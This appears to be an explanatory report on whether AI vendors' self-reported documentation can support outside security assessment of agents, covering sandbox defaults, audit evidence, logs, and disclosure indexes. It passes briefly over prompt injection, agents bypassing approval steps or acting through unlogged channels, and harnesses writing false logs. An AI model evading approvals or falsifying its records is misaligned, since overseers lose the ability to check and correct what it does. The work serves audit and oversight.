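# How far self-reported documentation can support outside assessment of AI system security

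## The documents, their authors and the questions assessors put to them

People outside the companies that build or sell AI systems use the companies' written descriptions to judge whether the systems are secure. Self-reported documentation is any description produced or approved by the organisation behind the product, from a long safety report to a one-word answer on a buyer's form. A third-party assessment is a judgment of the system by someone other than its developer or customer. An audit is a stricter kind of assessment, in which the auditor compares evidence with stated claims or standards and reports a conclusion.

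Buyers read these documents before signing a contract, and insurers read them before pricing a policy. Regulators require them by law. The templates in *TechOps* (2025), written for companies that must comply with the European Union's AI Act, include an overview of a system's architecture and a section on cybersecurity testing. Researchers who compile public indexes of AI products rely almost entirely on these documents, and auditors check the claims in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, notes that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products.

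Assessors who ask about security usually want to know a system's architecture and its security properties. The architecture is the parts of the deployed system (model, instructions, tools, memory, permissions, hosting) and how they connect. A security property is something that should hold even under attack, such as "the agent cannot send files outside the company". An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks by choosing and using software tools. Faults are more serious in agents than in chatbots because an agent can delete a folder or email a stranger without a person acting on its advice.

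Much of the published material describes a model, which is only one part of an AI system. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides templates for datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work because documentation practice there is "less mature". It defines a model so narrowly that the template does not cover even a filter that screens the model's output. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent agents, reports that HubSpot's Breeze agents run only on OpenAI's models. A buyer of Breeze could read everything OpenAI has published about those models and still not know which customer records the agent may change.

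### What companies publish, and who checks it

A model card briefly describes one model's purpose, test results and proper use. A system card is a developer's published report on a model or product, covering its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Companies use the term "system card" differently. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for their most capable models, while Meta's 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a transparency note, and Google relies mainly on model cards. No common format exists, so a missing heading in one company's card may not be significant.

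Product and developer documentation explains how to install and configure a product. Security white papers and "trust centre" pages collect a company's security policies and certificates for prospective buyers. In a vendor questionnaire, the buyer writes the questions and the vendor answers them. In a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company sets out which tests and safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable, so the document is mostly about the company's conduct rather than any one product. Certificates and attestation reports, such as SOC 2 reports, contain an outside assessor's opinion on a company's controls. A tool description is the text that tells an agent what a tool does. The agent normally sees this text and not the tool's code, so a false description can mislead the agent as well as the assessor.

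| Document | Author | Usual readers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model developer | Anyone | Rare |
| System card | Developer of the model or product | Anyone | Outside testers contribute some results; the developer controls the text |
| Product documentation | Vendor's technical staff | Usually anyone | Informal, by customers who follow it |
| White paper, trust centre page | Vendor's security and sales staff | Anyone, or customers under a confidentiality agreement | Rare for the text itself |
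| Questionnaire answers | Vendor | One buyer | Rare |
| Safety framework | Developer's management | Anyone | Rare |
| Certificate, attestation report | Outside assessor, using material from the company | Summary for anyone; full report often confidential | Yes, within a set scope |
| Tool description | Tool's programmer | The agent, and whoever connects the tool | Rare |

Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less detailed than those a company gives to customers, partners or regulators, especially where trade secrets are involved. An index maker who relies on public documents and a large buyer who receives fuller ones may therefore reach different verdicts on the same product without either making a mistake.

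### A worked example: does the agent's code run in a sandbox?

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files a program can access and which network addresses it can reach. Assessors ask about sandboxes because of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a web page, email or file and the AI system mistakes it for an instruction. A sandbox limits the damage from a prompt injection but does not prevent one.

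OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that run commands on a programmer's own computer. Both companies could truthfully answer "yes, we have a sandbox" on a questionnaire.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) states that on a user's own machine, Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, with the network off and file edits restricted to the current project. In the cloud, the agent works inside a container that OpenAI hosts. Users can approve running a command outside the sandbox when it fails inside. OpenAI's product documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, describes the same defaults. Elsewhere in its documentation, OpenAI lists the settings that remove the sandbox and the approval prompts, including one named "danger-full-access".

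Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, is off by default and covers only shell commands when turned on. The agent's own file tools run outside it, as do hooks (scripts that run automatically) and the local servers that connect the agent to other software. On native Windows, commands run with no sandbox. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user or an administrator has configured it to refuse to start.

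This documentation is unusually frank, and it shows how little an assessor can learn from a ticked box. A spreadsheet with a single "Sandbox?" column would have the same entry for a product that isolates commands by default and one that does so only when the user asks.

The accuracy of a self-report can also depend on the software version. Claude Code has a setting that forbids the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could override a user's choice of this setting. A security team that wrote "we have disabled unsandboxed retries" in an audit file might therefore have been right or wrong, depending on which release its programmers had installed and the settings in the projects they opened.

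A company's answer may not apply to all its customers. In its guide to isolation methods, Anthropic explains that cloud sessions run in a virtual machine that it manages, but that an organisation hosting the sessions itself is responsible for isolating them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers to run workloads in isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, which leaves isolation to the customer. Other statements describe a company's internal practices. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports "stricter isolation" as a step to secure its internal development and deployment, and in a separate article it describes the managed configuration and network policies under which its own staff use Codex. A hurried reader could wrongly assume that these measures apply to the product on sale.

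The remaining documents would help less. A trust centre page might include the line "customer workloads run in isolated environments", which could mean only that the host keeps each customer's data separate. A certificate might cover the company's offices and cloud accounts for the past year but not the agent. The programmer who wrote a tool description could have typed "runs code in a secure container" even if the tool didn't use one. Few safety frameworks would settle the question for a particular laptop. A useful answer for an assessor would name the product, version, default setting, customers it applies to and date.

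### Four grades of evidence

Everything in the example so far rests on the developer's word, which is the weakest grade of evidence. The PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, sets a standard for audit evidence, *AS 1105*. *AS 1105* states that evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. PCAOB guidance also warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. An assessor who finds the same sandbox claim in a system card, a help page and a questionnaire still has only the developer's word for it.

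Outside review makes a statement stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on what the reviewer did. An accountant who inspects samples of a company's records has done more than a consultant who reads the policy and finds it sensible. Some apparent reviews add no evidence. Staufer and colleagues had a second annotator check each entry in their index and invited companies to correct mistakes, but they did not probe the agents' behaviour. Their entry on an agent's sandbox is therefore still the developer's statement, carefully copied by academics.

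When outsiders test a system themselves, they don't have to take the developer's word on the point tested. Willison's (2025) *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* found that the command-line version of Codex builds its sandbox with Apple's Seatbelt mechanism on macOS and with two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, on Linux. It also found that by default the agent can write only to directories the user has approved and has no outgoing network access. These findings support what OpenAI wrote in its February card. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, which makes such work much easier. Most makers of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index keep their code closed, so outsiders are left with black-box testing, which means trying ordinary inputs and watching the outputs. Auditors also prefer first-hand evidence. According to guidance quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB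 offers guidance on using audit evidence from outside sources*, information an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than information obtained indirectly.

Even a good test shows only what the software did on the tester's machine. To learn what an agent did at a particular company last month, an assessor needs a record from that month. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguish between a configuration, which can show what an agent could do, and the record of a run, which alone shows what it did. Whether to trust that record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, and the strongest grade of evidence is a record that the developer could not have altered.

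The record of an agent's run normally comes from its harness, the software that calls tools on the model's behalf. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain, a running checksum that exposes later edits, and made it write false records in 28 runs. The records from all 28 runs passed verification, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them. When the researchers kept their own ledger outside the harness and compared the two, on one set of runs they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. For the sandbox question, a customer's own firewall log could serve as the second record, because it would show any connection that left the machine while the agent was supposedly offline.

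Evidence with a stronger grade often covers a narrower question. The firewall log, for example, records network traffic but not which files the agent read. The developer's statement may be the only evidence about the overall design of a closed product.

### Omission, inaccuracy and staleness

A document may be inadequate for an assessor because it is incomplete, wrong or out of date. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that documentation be informative, correct and fresh, which addresses all three problems.

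Omission is the easiest failure to detect but the hardest to interpret. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. They found documented sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation for 9 of their 30 agents, but some of the other 21 may well have undocumented sandboxes. Documentation can also be partial. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results, so a buyer knows that a test took place but not how it went. Some omissions are deliberate and defensible. For example, the draft from Amironesei and Dunietz advises companies to leave proprietary information out of public documents.

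Inaccuracy is a mismatch between the description and the system at the time of writing. Readers usually have to compare a document with something else to detect it. In its launch post for the Claude Code sandbox, Anthropic wrote that filesystem isolation "ensures that Claude can only access or modify specific directories". In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic wrote that sandboxed commands could by default read the entire computer, apart from certain denied directories. The launch post is about right on changing files but overstates the limits on reading them, and an attacker after passwords only needs to read. The mismatch need not have been deliberate, since "access" is a loose word and launch posts are short.

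Documentation can become outdated even if no one made a mistake. In the first system card for Codex, OpenAI listed the fact that the model "does not have network access" as a safeguard against two risks, harmful use and mistakes. By February 2026 the company was reporting that it had launched the cloud product with the network off and had since let users choose which sites the agent may reach in each project. An assessor who copied the original sentence into a risk register would have recorded a true statement, but both safeguards would later have weakened while the register stayed the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Outside tests become outdated in the same way. Willison's analysis dates from 24 December 2025, and OpenAI issued its card for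 a new Codex model six weeks later.

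## What a written security claim needs before anyone can check it

A document can be accurate and up to date and still contain claims that nobody could check. Suppose a firm writes of its AI agent that "a person approves every external email". The sentence doesn't give the approval rule, the period it covers, or where an auditor would find records of the approvals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues, uses this as its central example and explains what the firm would have to add.

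Under one definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when whoever makes it has specified four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each one, and the decision rule for reaching a verdict from the records. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" cannot be audited because it names no policy that an action could break.

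Setting these terms beforehand stops a firm from looking at its logs and then choosing whichever reading of its policy fits them. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues similarly that when an organisation explains a decision afterwards, the explanation may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

An auditable claim may still be false or impossible to settle. Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts for a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted when the records establish that the agent broke the policy. If the breach is something missing, such as an approval, the log that should record it must be complete for the period. The claim is supported when evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one met the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

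Several of the same researchers had already applied the concept of an undecidable case to single actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a log has no field for something the policy depends on, no number of logged events can show whether the agent complied. For example, a log that records each database query but not what the agent requested cannot show whether the agent followed a rule about which customers' records it may read.

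### The agent that emails documents

Zhao and colleagues follow the email claim through five states of evidence. They invented the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the reasoning but provides no measurements.

The firm's agent can read and summarise the documents in one folder and email files from it. The agent keeps its own log. An authorization server issues the agent's permissions, called grants, and logs each one and who approved it. All external email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs each delivery with a hash of the attachment, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.

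The firm's policy, P-7, requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is much narrower than "a person approves every external email". It leaves out emails without attachments, and P-7 allows one person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. Many readers of the original sentence would have assumed that it covered all external emails and that a person approved each one separately.

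Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. The auditor can tell from this what the agent could do, but can't check the claim about March, because a configuration contains no record of emails sent. The approval step might have worked every time, or the agent might have found a way around it.

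The auditor then obtains all three logs and checks one email. The server logged a user's approval of a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and hash match in all three logs. This email met P-7, but confirming the claim about March requires the same match for every other delivery.

On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a user's confirmation from the chat interface but lists no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. These records contradict the March claim. Because the claim was about every email, one email without a grant is enough to disprove it, even if all the others were properly approved or the firm had lost its other records. The finding does not show that the user didn't intend to send the file, or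 who is legally responsible.

For another email, the agent's log lists no grant and has no correlation identifier, the shared reference number that lets an auditor match entries across logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the auditor cannot determine whether the email was a violation and would be wrong to report one. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

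In the last state, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is also undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

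The distinction between a click in a chat window and a grant comes from *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft technical standard that Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) took to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor in September 2026. Under the July version, confirmations that an agent's interface collects "do not by themselves constitute authorization" (IETF, 2026), and developers must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. The successor is a work in progress and creates no legal duty. The firm itself made the rule that every such email needs a grant.

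### What it takes to support a claim

Zhao and colleagues give a short proof of why one bad email was enough to contradict the firm's claim, while no single good email could support it. They compare two possible histories of March. In both, the agent sends emails A and B with valid grants. In the second, it also sends email C without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". The argument applies to any set of records that would look the same whether the claim was true or false. Zhao and colleagues use it to derive three conditions that evidence about agents must meet.

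The auditor needs an independent record of the agent's actions. If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". In the email case, the gateway log provides this record, as long as every email must pass through the gateway. The auditor compares it with the agent's own log. An email that appears only in the gateway log may be one the agent failed to record, and an email that appears only in the agent's log may never have been sent.

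Logs can lose content by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had requested, because the software had refused them and logged neither the requests nor the refusals. Careful reading does not make up for such gaps. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the AI reader that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three human readers, voting by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

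The approval must also cover the details of the action. P-7 concerns a particular recipient and a particular file, so a log entry that reads "user approved" is not enough. If only the agent recorded the approval, or if the independent record omits the recipient, the independent records could be the same even if nobody had approved that email to that person. Accountants address a version of this problem by separating the person who approves a payment from the person who makes it, a separation that is lost when an agent logs its own approvals.

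Not all current guidance asks firms to log details such as an email's recipient. The IETF draft's minimum fields for an audit log include the agent, the user, the tool, the action requested and the time, but not the recipient of an email. A firm could therefore record every field on the list and still be unable to show who an approved email was meant for. OWASP (2025), a software-security organisation, lists tool misuse among the main threats in its Top 10 for agentic applications, and according to Zhao and colleagues, that entry does ask firms to log such details.

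Finally, the auditor needs evidence that the log is complete as well as unaltered. A signature or hash chain covers only the entries that exist, so if the agent never logged an email, the rest of the log still verifies. Giving an outsider a running fingerprint of the log does not reveal the omission either, because the fingerprint also covers only logged entries.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe the same problem outside agent logs. A company that sells verification tools checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the download had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. A fingerprint of a truncated page can be computed correctly and signed, even though it doesn't represent the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to carry a statement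 of what it covers and what it leaves out.

All three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a firm could meet them for email and still have an agent that sends files through another channel.

### Six claims that companies make about their agents

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six common claims and set each beside the drafts and guidelines that were current in September 2026.

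To check the claim "The deployed agent is the one we documented", an assessor needs a record of the run that identifies the model, the definitions of its tools and each control, such as an approval gate. These must match the versions in force. Remote attestation, a signed hardware statement of which software a machine has loaded, could supply part of that evidence. But the documentation may contain nothing to compare the controls with. The draft from Amironesei and Dunietz requires only one field in every model document, the one that identifies the model. Zhao and colleagues point out that approval gates have no defined field because the draft leaves whole systems to later work.

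NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) shows that the agency originally listed system documentation as a possible part of the project and then proposed to drop it. The draft still lets a company add fields to its own document and lets anyone write a "profile", an extension for a particular use, that includes more. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an advocacy group, objected to the omission. The group argued that many of AI's most significant risks arise from how components interact and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist.

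To check the claim that "every external action is logged," an auditor compares the agent's log with an independent record that every relevant action must reach, looking for entries missing from either one. The entries need the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient and the file. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not specify which records would settle such a claim. No auditor can rule out that an action bypassed every recorded path. For instance, a mail gateway would not record a file that the agent uploaded through a web browser.

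The claim "a person approves every external transmission" holds only if a user-approved grant covered each transmission and its details and was valid at the time. An auditor can check this, but not what the approver understood or who is legally responsible. Asking a person to approve each email separately may not help, because people who see many requests can start accepting whatever the machine proposes. Zhao and colleagues prefer that people approve a defined batch, which an auditor can still check.

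To check the claim "the agent follows policy P", an auditor needs the text of the policy that was in force and the records of actions and approvals to compare it with. This works for rules that can be checked against a log field, such as "no attachment without a grant", but not for rules like "discloses no identifying information", because someone would have to judge what each message reveals. Many of the rules that matter most to a security team require that kind of judgment.

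An auditor can check only part of the claim "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." The auditor can check the signatures against a fingerprint that another party holds, and can test completeness against a record that the agent does not write. Passing both checks would not justify "tamper-proof", because these techniques detect changes but do not prevent them. The auditor also cannot test completeness for events that no second record covers.

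Zhao and colleagues analyse the claim that an evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege, meaning configurations that grant more access than the task needs. This is narrower than the claim they mention at the outset, "Our evaluation shows the agent is safe to deploy." To check the narrower claim, an auditor needs the exact version that the company tested, the results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a way to repeat the run.

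A company that publishes only an overall score can be accurate and still tell a buyer very little. Results on CatchBench, a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, illustrate this. A set of rules based on OWASP's guidance scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, where misses and false alarms both lower the score. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another source, a rule that looked only at the order of items in the configuration scored 1.000, so a high score there mostly reflects how the source was put together.

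Assessors still can't tell whether a good score would carry over to a new deployment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals, addresses this problem. Zhao and colleagues quote its warning that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets".

### Weak points in the argument

The proofs rely on a simplified model of the firm, in which the agent and the team that runs it may leave things out of their records but never invent an action. This assumption is generous to the firm, because Dai and colleagues showed that an agent's software can write false records. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records.

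Dropping this assumption does not help any firm escape the three conditions, because a firm that can also invent entries is harder to clear. It does weaken the case for finding a contradiction. The gateway log showed that someone sent the press email, but only the agent's own log tied the email to the agent. If that log might contain invented entries, the auditor would need the gateway log to show who the sender was. Few firms would fabricate evidence against themselves, but faulty software might produce false entries.

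The model also assumes that independent records are accurate and beyond the control of the audited party. In the email case, other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server, so their logs are independent enough for an internal auditor. But an outside assessor who distrusts the whole firm would count all three logs as coming from one source. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary that could not have altered it unnoticed. On their four-step scale, logs that the provider controls rank only one step above the agent's own account of its actions. Higher grades require an outside witness to the log or records made inside protected hardware.

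Sometimes an outside party already holds a suitable record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their own ledger byte for byte. The agent's operators could not have changed those copies, but the copies cover only the messages between the agent's software and the model, not what the agent then did with a file.

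The method draws openly on financial assurance. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, practitioners ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. ISA 315, a standard for auditing accounts, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the firm recorded every event). Zhao and colleagues adapt both ideas but leave out sampling, auditor independence and materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters).

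Because the verdicts leave out materiality, a firm with one unapproved email among ten thousand gets the same verdict as a firm that approved nothing. This is reasonable if a single leaked file would be a disaster, but many buyers would want to know the rate of unapproved emails. A firm could write a tolerance into its decision rule, such as "at least 99.9% of emails", but the three verdicts as defined apply only to claims about every action.

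The March claim has a larger limit for anyone interested in security, because it covers what happened in one month, while a security property concerns what could happen under attack. An agent might have a perfect record in March because nobody tried to trick it, then send the whole folder to a stranger after its first prompt injection in April. The auditor would still have been right to report "supported" in March. To judge a security property, an assessor also needs the system's configuration and the results of attacks on it. Of the six claims, the one about evaluations can establish the least.

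A firm could also fill in all four elements badly. Brandes tested a standard automated format check on 164 faulty variants of three invented decision records. The check caught every variant that lacked a required field and no others. It accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all empty. Someone therefore has to read the policy and judge whether it is specific enough that the firm could violate it.

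Nobody has yet shown that auditors reach better verdicts with this method. Zhao and colleagues did not test it, but they describe an experiment in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields and logs, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, which may be "undecidable".

### Could public documents ever be enough?

A company could publish all four elements of an auditable claim now: the policy with a version number, the period covered, the logs and who or what writes them, and how the company would decide whether it had followed the policy. Readers would then know more precisely what the company was promising than they would from "a person approves every external email."

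Supporting the claim requires records of individual actions. Those records contain customers' files, recipients' addresses and employees' names, so a company could rarely publish them. Often the vendor does not have them. If a firm buys an email agent and runs it on its own systems, for example, the gateway log belongs to the buyer. In that case, a vendor who advertises that "every external action is logged" can vouch for the product's design but not for what happened at any customer.

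An assessor therefore cannot decide claims about conduct from public documents, just as the auditor of the email agent could not decide the claim from the configuration. Public documents are more useful for claims about design. Anthropic's statement that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default answers a question about the product, though only on Anthropic's word. Public documents can also count against a company. OpenAI's documentation lists settings that remove Codex's approval prompts, which refutes any claim that Codex can never act without approval.

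Companies could publish some evidence without exposing anyone. A firm could post a fingerprint of its log every day, which would reveal none of the contents and make it hard to rewrite the log later. But an email the agent never logged would not affect the fingerprint, so even a series of fingerprints that showed no tampering could not support the March claim either.

The definition requires records that an auditor can obtain, but they need not be public. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can have it. If a vendor offers "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record the agent does not write. Nian and colleagues propose a short public form, the Auditability Card, and Zhao and colleagues suggest publishing it beside each claim so that readers know which records exist. The card would be self-reported,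 so a buyer would be taking the vendor's word for the list of records, but could then ask to see them.

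## What counts of public disclosure show

Public documents are more useful for answering questions about a product's design than about its behavior, so it matters how much of the design companies publish. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure this by drawing up a list of topics and recording which ones each company's public documents cover.

For security, the most useful count is the survey of thirty agents by Staufer and colleagues, because it covers whole products as well as the models inside them. From 95 candidates, they chose agents that could act with little supervision, needed no programming skill to set up, and either attracted a lot of public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. Twelve are chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, five operate a web browser or a device's screen, and thirteen are platforms for businesses to build their own agents.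 The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from price to emergency stops, as of 31 December 2025.

The researchers used only public sources: documentation, websites, demonstration videos, papers and company policies. Where they could, they opened an account and looked at the product, but they ran no tests. Developers had four weeks to correct the draft entries. About a quarter replied in some form, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the thirty agents, so developers have not seriously challenged most of the entries.

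The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty (56%), compared with about 8% of the other 1,110 fields. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

The 56% is a rough measure of how much developers leave undisclosed about security. One of each agent's eight safety fields is for benchmark results, which mostly concern ability. Another is for known incidents, which security researchers and victims usually report. If an agent has no reported incidents, that field could be blank because its developer had nothing to disclose. Manus, a general-purpose agent, had an entry in only one of the eight fields. That entry appears to be about its security problems, since Manus is among the eight agents with known incidents or reported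 security concerns.

| Published information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 25 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A company-wide safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing of the agent by a third party | 3 |

The items near the top of the table mostly concern the company, and few developers publish the items near the bottom, which concern the agent. The nine agents with documented isolation are mostly coding tools and browser agents. Seven of the thirteen business platforms describe guardrails that a customer can set up but do not mention sandboxing or containment.

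### What a blank entry means

The survey uses "None found" for no public information and "None" for confirmed absence, but its guide for annotators differs. The guide reserves "None found" for cases where the annotator is confident that the information does not exist, adds "UNSURE" for cases where it might exist somewhere, and does not include "None". Under either definition, "None found" describes the public record, not the agent.

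Readers comparing editions of *The AI Agent Index* could misread "None" because its meaning changed. The first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems and used "None" or "Unknown" whenever no information was available, so "None" there may mean only that nobody found anything. In the next year's edition, "None" means that absence was confirmed.

Confirmed absence is the more useful entry, though it doesn't come from testing. The researchers could confirm it from documentation, the product's interface or a developer's reply. But a vendor has little reason to falsely report that its product lacks a safeguard, so an assessor can give such an admission more weight than a claim to have one.

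How much to infer from "None found" depends partly on how good the search was. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they publish about their leading models. For six companies, its researchers searched by hand and also had an AI agent search the same kinds of source. On average, out of 100 topics per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13, and the researchers found material that the agent had missed on 8. The researchers were specialists who spent weeks on the search, so a buyer's security team with only an afternoon will miss more.

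The meaning of a blank entry also depends on how often vendors document the features they have. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents run in a sandbox and that 60% of vendors with a sandbox document it. Out of 100 agents, 30 would have a documented sandbox and 70 would have a blank entry, but 20 of those 70, or 29%, would still have a sandbox. If 90% of vendors with a sandbox documented it, there would be 55 blank entries, and only five of those agents, or 9%, would have one. The survey has no estimate of this rate, so an assessor cannot tell how many of its 21 agents without documented isolation actually lack it.

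Vendors advertise compliance certificates on their sales pages, so a missing certificate is probably more informative than a missing sandbox description. However, four of the five agents with no documented compliance standard come from companies incorporated in China, and Staufer and colleagues caution that those companies may comply without saying so publicly.

### Many certificates, few tests

The survey's third-party testing field excludes general compliance audits, so 25 agents can have a documented standard while only three, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, have documented outside tests. The researchers found no information on outside testing for another 23 agents. They do not explain the remaining four, but partial disclosures like HubSpot's may account for some of them.

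HubSpot sells customer relationship software, and its Breeze platform lets businesses create agents from templates. While someone is designing an agent, that person is in control and actions require approval by default. Once the agent is running, a change in the data can trigger it to act in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop it. A business that read only about the default setting would misunderstand how these agents behave in use.

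HubSpot documents its compliance more thoroughly. The researchers list SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA as compliance certifications, although GDPR is a law on personal data and HIPAA is a law on health records. HubSpot also names Purple Llama, a set of safety tools from Meta, as a protection layer around the model. An outside firm, Packetlabs, ran a penetration test on Breeze, but a buyer can't tell whether the test covered the agents closely or little more than the website's login page.

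In their case study, the researchers write that Breeze's focus on internal databases creates "a natural sandbox". This description is generous, because an agent confined to a company's customer database can do little harm to outsiders but still works with the records the company most wants to protect. The phrase is the researchers' interpretation of the product's design, and a reader who skims could mistake it for a control that HubSpot built.

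### Scores for companies and their models

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues, first published in 2023, is older and more elaborate. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on its flagship model. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

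The mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The drop in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open, because the researchers had rewritten the test and the companies scored differed between years. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine were unchanged. Some indicators became harder to meet. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

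Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. This is somewhat better evidence of a decline, though the test still differed between the two years. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31. (Wan and colleagues also give Meta's one-year fall as 23 points, but that is its fall since 2023.) IBM rose from 64 to 95, so being in this industry does not force a company to be secretive.

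About ten of the indicators concern security, including bug bounties, a process for reporting vulnerabilities, legal protection for well-meaning outside researchers, the reporting of security incidents, and defences against attack in the company's own products and those of its customers. Companies averaged 43% on the subdomain that contains the first four. IBM scored full marks, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero.

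Eight of the 13 companies describe how they protect their model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, from theft. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to secure their weights had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to their own index, which prompted new disclosures. The improvement helps anyone worried about stolen models, but a customer choosing an email agent learns little from it about how safe their own files will be.

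Companies also list safeguards more often than they publish evidence that the safeguards work. Eight of the 13 list the safeguards they added to the model after its main training. Only three of them, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, publish any measurement of how effective those safeguards are. None publishes the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the measurement.

### Who wrote the reports

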